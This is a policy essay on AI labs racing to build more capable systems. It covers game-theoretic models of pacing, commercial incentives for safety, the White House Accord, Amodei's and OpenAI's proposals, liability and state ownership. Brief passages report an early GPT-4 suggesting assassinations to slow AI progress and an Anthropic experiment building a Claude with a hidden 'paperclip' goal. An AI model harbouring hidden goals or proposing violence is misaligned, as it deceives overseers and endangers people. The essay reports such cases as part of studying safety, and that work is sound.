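When the risk is high, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. At low risk, either firm would abandon a shared slowdown, and if both also discount the future heavily enough, no threat of retaliation can stop them from racing. Risk counts as low here relative to the profits at stake, so the public, which would bear most of the damage, might still want a slowdown.

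In the middle region, a simple threat can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever if either stops. They don't need a signed agreement, but each has to believe that the other understands the arrangement.

Firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing even when the risk is high. If they waited for safety to catch up, they would give up a lot of growth and still face the risk from their existing systems in the meantime. Mutual restraint is therefore least likely in an industry where capability is already far ahead of safety.

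Labs lose less by holding back when progress on safety is faster. If the threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. This is more encouraging than Gan's result that racing labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up.

### How afraid the labs would have to be

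A fast-growing business would find this condition hard to meet. Suppose profits grow at 40% a year if both firms race and 20% if both pace. The effective hazard must then be at least 20% a year, which is about an 18% chance of disaster in each year of racing. The median AI researcher in the surveys that Gan mentions puts the total risk at only 5% to 10%.

Real AI companies have been growing much faster than this. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025. The model would require such growth to continue forever, which is impossible for any company, and revenue isn't profit. But while such growth lasts, a lab gives up a lot by slowing down, and only an extreme danger would justify that on financial grounds alone.

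One reply is that the people who run labs care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms give any weight to the harm a disaster would do to others. Several heads of labs say they consider the danger serious. The paper reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements may help move expectations from racing to pacing, which is what matters in the middle region. They are weaker evidence of how serious the labs think the danger is, since a lab loses little by endorsing a slowdown that its rivals may never join.

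The model also assumes that only the most capable firm creates danger, which is the only reason a rival can catch up harmlessly in the leader's plan. In Gan's model, every lab contributes to the hazard. The model with the leader's plan also has only two firms, whereas with five labs, four others would have to follow the leader.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has known exactly how capable the other is, but real labs use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no danger. A firm that secretly races through the lag builds a lead that its rival can never close, because the rival can respond by racing only after it has fallen behind.

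Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same. Pacing is still worth 0.400. Under the paper's formula, cheating is worth 0.345 without a lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing stops being an equilibrium at a lag of about 0.61, even though both firms would still prefer it to racing. The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so the lag can't be converted into months.

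If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can remain an equilibrium however long the lag is. Racing can too, under the weaker definition of equilibrium that the paper uses for hidden models, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organization METR, inside each lab to track unreleased models. Anthropic's position, as thezvi reads it, is to accept evaluators even if other labs don't, but to slow down only with the industry. This makes sense for a firm in the model's middle region, because evaluators shorten the lag and so make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, while slowing alone would still lose money.

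The value of this visibility depends on what labs can do with it. Information made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but teams in that model chose their precautions only once. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting their speed, so information lets them punish a firm that cheats. But evaluators would have to cover every lab capable of racing, including those abroad, or the covered labs would still worry about a hidden rival.

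### Why customers might pay for caution

Selling safety doesn't require this kind of trust between rivals. In Tsoy's analysis, even a supplier with no liability for accidents profits from making them rarer, because it can negotiate a higher fee. If extra safety training saves each of ten customers $1 million and the supplier has half the bargaining power, it can collect about $5 million. It would spend up to that much on the training, even though the customers save $10 million in total.

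The supplier gets a smaller share if it charges by use, because a higher price per use makes customers use the model less. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue comes largely from usage.

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this has worked in practice. Businesses want a model that follows instructions, rarely makes things up and doesn't reveal company secrets. Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure. Amodei argues that selling to businesses also avoids the incentive to make products addictive, which companies have when they earn money from consumers' attention.

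Some safety methods directly improve the product. An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is an investment in safety that a company also expects to raise its profits, typically within a year. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A volunteer who tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, tuned purely to be helpful, found that it would suggest assassinating people to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public, and further training made the model safer and more valuable.

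Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may also improve both profits and safety. It can help engineers find ordinary faults and might reveal that a model is deceiving its users. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, breaks research questions into small steps that people can check. This gives its customers more reliable answers and makes the system easier to supervise.

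However, a company that discovers a windfall has a reason to keep it secret, which stops its rivals from becoming safer too. A windfall may also improve only the behavior that customers can see. A customer who gets good answers can't tell whether training has removed a hidden goal or only taught the model not to show it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on this problem. A researcher was building a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to find out whether training on human feedback would remove that goal.

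### Staff and reputation

A careful lab may find it easier to hire and keep researchers. Anthropic's history supports this. Its seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety, and the company they started became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Kahn reports that by the summer of 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from businesses that build on its models, while OpenAI was earning $2.9 billion.

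Staff pressure has limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for pacing (cited in Fudenberg and Koh). They presumably didn't expect their employers to manage it unaided. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but Sharma, a researcher who resigned from the company, wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

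Labs also have reason to fear the publicity from an accident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a failure to manage safety risks could harm its brand. But at least one embarrassing incident did no visible harm to its sales. In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool against about 30 targets, according to NDTV Profit. Over the following year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This is a weak test, because Anthropic caught the hackers itself and few of the attacks succeeded. A serious accident caused by the model could be much more expensive.

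### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that market pressure will also make other labs safer, which he calls a "race to the top". A leading lab adopts a safety practice, customers and staff come to expect it, and rivals copy it so that they don't look worse. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* traces this idea to Anthropic's founding. The founders believed that powerful AI would arrive whatever they did, so they thought labs that cared about safety had to stay at the frontier to influence the others.

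There is some evidence that safety practices spread between labs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that share features with Anthropic's. Dubach cautions that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies independently, which makes the race to the top hard to disprove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence about whether the voluntary measures several labs have adopted work in the long run.

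A better test would be whether rivals copy a practice that takes significant time or capability from them, such as a six-month delay, since a lab can publish a framework without giving up much capability. Dubach also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. This seems doubtful for practices that win customers, since companies imitate successful competitors. It is more convincing for practices that customers never notice.

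A race to the top also commits the leader to speed, because rivals don't have to copy a lab that falls behind. In a press profile reproduced on Readwise, Amodei concedes that "You can't really fight the market head-on". The strategy can therefore spread precautions that let a lab stay at the frontier, but it gives a lab little reason to slow down.

### What business customers choose

Anthropic's sales are the best available evidence that safety is profitable, since no other leading lab has made caution so central to its image. Kahn cites a Menlo Ventures survey that estimated Anthropic's share of the business market in 2025 at about a third, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo is an Anthropic investor, and OpenAI disputes the figures.

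Kahn attributes much of this success to performance, above all in writing code. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for one of its products because it was good at generating code. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Microsoft, though a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some tasks because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations.

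Customers also pay more for Claude than for its rivals, though they may be paying for accuracy rather than safety. Kahn says that most businesses will pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, and he expects this to change if the models become more alike. An IBM executive told him that a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. Testing whether customers will pay for safety would require two equally capable models, one safer and more expensive, and the market has not offered buyers that choice.

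Sales in 2026 again seem to have followed performance. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi calls disappointing for the company. He blames the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of several recent Anthropic models and on an impressive OpenAI model, and he expects growth to recover because Anthropic's newest model is better. Anthropic's prospectus gives a similar account of how Claude spreads. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes it as saying that people who "experience Claude's value firsthand" promote it at work. Employees can easily notice that a model saves them time, but not that it is less likely to cause a disaster.

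The *International AI Safety Report* gives the general reason for this difference. Companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace to its source. If a chatbot leaks a bank's customer data, the bank knows which supplier is responsible and can switch to another. But if a model helps somebody develop a weapon, the bank may never learn of it.

Supporters of the commercial argument can reply that the same safeguards often protect both customers and the public. Kahn reports that customers value how hard it is to push Claude past its limits, whether the danger is a leaked secret or instructions for a biological weapon. A bank that pays for these safeguards to protect itself also gives everyone else some protection from such weapons. This reply works for safeguards that customers already want, but it doesn't identify a commercial reason for a lab to delay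 a model that customers are eager to buy.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure, and that its people "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff", according to Fortune. If safety fully paid for itself, it would ease that pressure. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a lab can evidently bear some safety costs that it doesn't recoup and stay at the frontier.

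## The case for binding rules on privately owned labs

Neither customers nor the fear of a disaster gives a lab much reason to delay a model that its rivals are about to sell. Supporters of binding rules conclude that the rivals should have to wait too. They see no need to change who owns the labs, because they think the profit motive makes a lab careless mainly when carelessness helps it gain on its rivals.

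In the invented example, all three labs would rather everyone delayed, but each is $2 billion better off carrying on. A law that requires the delay and reliably fines violators more than $2 billion makes delaying the more profitable choice for each lab, so all three get the result they prefer. This works even if their owners don't trust one another or care more about the public.

OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). A law requiring every lab to have the same safeguards would remove that reason for relaxing them.

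But the law's effect depends heavily on what it covers. It could require safety effort, such as tests, audits or a minimum amount of safety research, or it could limit how fast labs develop stronger models. A lab that meets safety-effort requirements is safer at any given speed, but it can still win customers by going faster.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

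1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
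4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On binding rules, the signatories say only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

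The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan argues that it won't slow the race. His model can show what would happen if the audits led every lab to spend more of its computing power on safety research, but it can't measure how well the audits would work.

| Every lab's safety share | Research share if labs race | Risk if labs race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
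| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk by only 21 percentage points, partly because extra computing power has diminishing returns. In the model, half of what the labs learn about safety requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the amount they dedicate. Five times as much computing power therefore makes them learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

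The other reason is that the labs speed up. Once they learn faster, another month of delay removes slightly less danger, so it is no longer worth the chance of losing the lead. The labs raise research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 54%. By Gan's formulas, it would fall to about 46% if they kept research at 50%.

The model probably exaggerates this response because Gan leaves out revenue during the race. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for research has none left to serve customers. That does no harm in the model, but a real lab would soon run out of money.

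The 4% figure also depends on a very strict rule, under which labs would use less than 2% of their computing power for research. If the rule delayed labs by at most 12 months and the safety share stayed at its original 5%, the risk would be 47%, only somewhat better than the 54% from raising the safety share alone. Gan's results therefore support a rule on speed, but a mild one would lose most of the advantage.

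Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each lab choose its speed. The audits might slow labs in a way the model leaves out, since the companies have promised to fix the faults that audits find, and repairs take time. The length of the delay would depend on how serious a fault the auditor was willing to report, and each company chooses its own auditor.

### What existing laws require

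The main AI laws in the European Union and the US states also regulate safety effort and disclosure, not the pace of development. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A lab would lose sales if its model were withdrawn, but it could carry on training the next one.

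California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. Anthropic supported several state laws of this kind, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

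### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed a stronger law on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines five principles for federal legislation. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes the principles in detail.

The first principle, risk assessment, would require companies to assess a model before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, and to report serious incidents publicly. These requirements would cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but doubts that a law could define a risk report that a company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate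 policy.

Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and dangers to national security. The regulator could block a model that was too dangerous, which nobody can do under the Accord.

Under the third principle, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit evaluators, but according to thezvi, neither has given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

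The fourth principle limits how fast AI can improve itself. When a lab finished a significantly stronger model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones. The regulator could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. With a 90-day wait, a lab could start using a new model to develop later ones at most about four times a year, however fast training became. But the wait wouldn't limit how much better each model is than the last, and labs could use older models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

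Anthropic itself plans to wait only 14 days at first, though it may extend this. The difference fits the argument for a common rule, because the company is asking for a law several times as strict as the limit it will accept alone. (It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.)

The fifth principle is pacing. A law could limit the computing power that labs use to make AI more capable, which is close to Gan's common rule. Or it could bar them from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level until they have adequate safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second option, with a regulator setting the thresholds.

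Under a limit on computing power, better safeguards don't help a lab get ahead, whereas under capability thresholds the first lab to build adequate safeguards can move on first, so safety research becomes a way to win. But labs might also compete to pass the test with as little effort as possible. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet judge a model's future dangers reliably enough for case-by-case approval, and that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval (cited in Common Dreams). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would avoid such judgments altogether by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until federal rules are in place.

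Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei called for in his essay. In the fall of 2026, the company gave members of Congress a draft bill that required testing, outside evaluation and incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for one.

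The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Amodei has since promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities. A good test of that promise would be whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains the last two principles.

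### OpenAI's reply

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman say shared standards are essential so that progress doesn't put more cautious labs at a disadvantage.

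They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while its systems became much more capable.

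Both proposals would make progress depend on safeguards, and Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step toward a common measure. They differ mainly on who decides, since Amodei wants a law and OpenAI describes standards that labs would agree on. As Diario TI notes, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. Its proposal deals with capability more directly than the Accord does, but without enforcement, each lab would still gain by secretly going faster.

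### Making labs pay for the harm they cause

Some people would prefer to let labs decide how fast to develop AI and make them pay for any damage, so that no regulator has to know the right speed. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a federal law that would require developers to disclose their safety practices but would not regulate development itself. People harmed by AI would sue under existing common law.

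Liability works only if the lab can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a company with assets of w can't lose more than w, so if w is less than h, it minimizes x + p(x)w instead. A lab worth $1 trillion would treat a $50 trillion disaster as if it cost $1 trillion.

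In the earlier example of a single lab, the disaster also destroys the company, so a court would have nothing left to take and liability would give the lab no extra reason to delay. Liability works much better against smaller accidents, such as a $1 billion cyberattack, because a large lab could pay for the whole loss.

The type of liability also matters. Suppose the disaster harms others but leaves the lab's $1 trillion in assets intact, and that a $3 billion delay would cut its probability from 1% to 0.9%. If the lab must pay however careful it was, the delay lowers its expected payments from $10 billion to $9 billion. That saves only $1 billion, so the lab won't spend $3 billion on it. If the lab must pay only when it was negligent, and a court would consider the delay necessary, delaying saves the whole $10 billion, so the lab will delay.

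Amodei favors liability based on fault, in which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He would keep it alongside his proposed rules, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued. Liability is difficult to apply to the largest risks because courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care and still be able to collect payment after a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would make labs pay in advance. An insurer could charge dangerous labs more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. In the single-lab example, if the insurer priced the risk exactly, the delay would cut the premium by $1 billion for each $1 trillion of coverage. The lab needs another $2 billion to make the delay worthwhile, so it would need more than $2 trillion of coverage. It's hard to see how a private insurer could pay a claim that large, and nobody has data for pricing the risk. *When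 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more optimistic about a mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks, encourages a specialized insurer or one that the labs own together, and bars a lab from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone.

Liability and insurance could help a great deal if they worked as intended, but labs would still have a reason to hurry because they would still be competing. In Gan's model, making each lab account for all the hazard it causes to the industry lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, while the common rule lowers it to 6%.

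### Subsidies for computing power

A government could also pay labs to be careful. In the invented example, paying each of the three labs just over $2 billion would persuade them all to delay, at a total cost of about $6 billion. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the less direct method of changing the price of computing power. Labs in their model divide spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. The researchers calculate each lab's choice numerically.

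When the labs are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In that case, labs that can afford less computing power lose more performance than safety. If safety grows faster, a higher price makes the race more dangerous, and a subsidy would be better.

When the labs differ, subsidizing the more productive one is often better for safety than subsidizing the one behind. Making computing power cheaper for the lab behind can narrow the gap, which gives both labs more to gain from cutting precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a close race. A large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that lab gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

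Subsidizing the most cautious lab can also backfire. In the model, the subsidy usually helps if that lab takes the danger much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes a disaster more likely if the lab is only slightly more cautious. A government would therefore need to know how cautious each lab is, and every lab would have a reason to exaggerate its caution.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law prohibits many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). That month, a consumer lawsuit alleged that labs had already agreed to slow down. Whether or not they had, the lawsuit shows that labs face a legal risk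 when they discuss pacing. By November, lawyers were advising labs on how to limit that risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

Agreements about safety effort probably carry less antitrust risk than agreements about speed. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that gives qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. The Accord's signatories may still face questions because they plan to meet regularly to set standards. A private agreement to develop more slowly would be harder to defend, although it would do more to slow the race.

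This objection to voluntary pacts strengthens the case for a law. Companies don't need an agreement with one another to obey a statute, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation together. OpenAI's plan for standards among labs is therefore more exposed to the objection than Amodei's. Customers would still lose something if better models arrived later, but Congress would have decided that the loss was worthwhile.

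### Protecting the leading firms

Critics also suspect that the leading labs want rules to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that new firms and open-source developers would suffer. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

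One response is to exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses, which is how the United States often regulates finance and insurance. It argues that definitions based on a model's features, such as the computing power used to train it, quickly go out of date. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Start-ups would avoid the cost of compliance, but a serious challenger would have to start paying it just as it was catching up.

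The design of a rule on speed determines whether it protects the leader. If every lab must spend the same small share of its computing power on research, the leader is likely to stay ahead. If labs must stop at a capability threshold until they have adequate safeguards, the leader has to stop first, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. The second design is harder to describe as a cartel, but it might leave several labs almost level, which is when the temptation to cut precautions is greatest.

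The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation. He argues that industries usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry (UA.News). Anthropic's draft bill is still a reason for suspicion, mostly because it would have restricted the government's power over the leading labs.

### Enforcement

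A rule that labs can break unnoticed won't stop them from racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares limits on AI with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but from outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

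A government has more options within its own borders, where it can demand records, protect whistleblowers and put inspectors inside labs, as Amodei's third principle would require. Inspectors could check a 90-day wait from usage logs more easily than judge whether safeguards were adequate. They would also need enough access to notice if a lab described capability research as safety work.

Penalties must also be large. In the three-lab example, a fine must exceed $2 billion to deter violations if regulators always catch violators, and $4 billion if they catch half. The $1 million maximum under SB 53 is far too small. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $2.1 billion for a company with sales of $70 billion, which is enough only if detection is almost certain. Blocking a model deters more strongly than either fine because it takes away the early release that the lab broke the rule to get.

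### Developers outside the rule

An American law can regulate foreign models sold in the United States, but it can't easily stop a lab in another country from training them. If foreign developers don't slow down, they may overtake American labs and reduce the benefit of the delay.

Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills on chips and the equipment used to make them. He would also block Chinese access to data centers abroad, protect American models from theft and restrict distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If these measures worked, American labs could slow down without losing their lead. thezvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead to be considerably more cautious than Amodei proposes.

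Export controls would do nothing to make a foreign lab want to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players, in which the one behind may sprint while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Controls can still slow the sprint, which helps if American labs use the extra time for safety. But a binding rule on those labs would have to be loose enough to let them stay ahead of the fastest developer it doesn't cover.

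## The case for state ownership

An owner can tell a lab to wait, whereas a regulator has to spell out in advance what private labs may do and then catch any lab that does something else. Supporters of state ownership want the government to have an owner's power, though many care at least as much about sharing the profits. Several arrangements that people call nationalization achieve only one of these aims.

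### Who decides and who profits

| Form | Who decides on speed | Who profits from speed |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The company | Mostly private shareholders, partly the public |
| Controlling share | The government, if it uses its votes | Public and private shareholders |
| Government contractor | The government for the contracted work, the company for the rest | The company, if the contract rewards speed |
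| Public laboratory | The government, for that laboratory only | The public |
| Full nationalization | The government, for every lab | The public |

The US government already holds minority stakes in other industries. In August 2025, it agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest shareholder, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The government has no equity in U.S. Steel, but a "golden share" lets it veto plant closures and other important decisions. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government stop a release without giving it any profit from releases that go ahead.

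A contractor stays private and works to the government's specification. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might be able to force such contracts on companies under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry. The same law might let the government reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization without a change of owner, though lawyers dispute whether it is feasible.

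A public laboratory would leave the private labs free to carry on as before. Only full nationalization, or a controlling share in every lab, would let the government set the speed of the whole domestic industry. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and at valuations reported in 2026, nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost almost $3 trillion.

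### One owner for every lab

Labs with the same owner have no commercial reason to race one another. In Gan's model, the hurdle for another month of delay is Nr + κ(N−1)π, or about 8.3% with three racing labs.

Gan states the formula for two or more labs, but it extends easily to one. If N is 1, the contest term is multiplied by zero and the other term is r, so the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month. This is the same hurdle as under a common rule, so the takeoff again lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 6%. The owner also has no rival that might secretly break the agreement.

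This calculation assumes that merging the labs leaves the total hazard unchanged at any given research share. Suppose instead that each lab adds its own hazard and the new owner closes two of the three. By Gan's formulas, the remaining lab would have a hurdle of 0.75%, finish the takeoff in 55 months and run a risk of about 4%. It would go faster than three labs under a common rule but be safer, because two sources of hazard would be gone.

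Taking over only some of the labs achieves much less. If a merger leaves two labs racing, the risk is still 53%. If the government buys one of three labs and almost stops its research, the other two keep racing and the risk is 57%, the same as when a private lab slows down alone.

A private monopoly would have the same hurdle of 0.25%, because the calculation doesn't require the owner to be a government. Public ownership adds only a reason to count losses to citizens, which a private owner would ignore. In the invented example, the three labs are worth $3 trillion together, and everyone else would lose another $48 trillion in a disaster. If all three labs delay, the chance of disaster falls by 0.3 percentage points. A private owner of all three would pay up to $9 billion for that reduction, while a government that counted everyone's losses would pay up to $153 billion.

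Both owners would therefore accept the delay in the example, which costs the three labs $3 billion in total, but they would disagree about a delay that cost $50 billion. They would disagree less in Gan's model, because the danger there is so great that even a selfish monopoly almost stops its research.

Labs could also keep racing if a government owned all of them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that ownership and competition are separate questions, since state-owned firms can compete with one another and a private firm can be a monopoly. If a government kept three labs and gave the largest budget to whichever produced the best model, their managers would again have a reason to hurry.

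### What a contract leaves out

The other theoretical argument for public ownership applies even to a lab with no rivals. Hart and colleagues ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private company, using prisons as their main example. They note that regulations work like an incomplete contract, so their reasoning also applies to a private lab under safety rules.

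In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i). The contract is too vague to forbid the cost cutting or to guarantee payment for the improvement. One real case was a private detention center for immigrants in New Jersey, whose operator saved money by hiring former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

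Society does best if the manager keeps cutting costs until the last unit of effort saves one unit more than the damage it does:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A private owner keeps the savings and doesn't pay for the damage, and so continues until

c′(e) = 1.

Each further unit of cost-cutting effort saves less than the one before, so the private owner cuts costs too much. An AI lab, for example, might replace a thorough safety test with a cheaper one that still satisfies the wording of the law.

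A public manager needs the government's permission to cut costs, so the two bargain over the savings minus the damage. That removes the incentive to cut too much. But the manager gets only half of the net gain, and even less if the government could use the idea without its inventor. If λ (lambda) is the fraction of the gain that depends on keeping this particular manager, the public manager stops when

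(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1,

which is too soon.

Private owners and public managers also both do too little to improve quality. The best level is where β′(i) = 1. A private owner has to negotiate what the government pays for an improvement and gets half its value, so the owner stops at β′(i)/2 = 1. A public manager stops at λβ′(i)/2 = 1, and so improves quality even less unless the manager is irreplaceable.

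The table shows an invented example in which cost cutting saves 4√e and does damage of e, and quality work is worth 4√i, all in millions of dollars.

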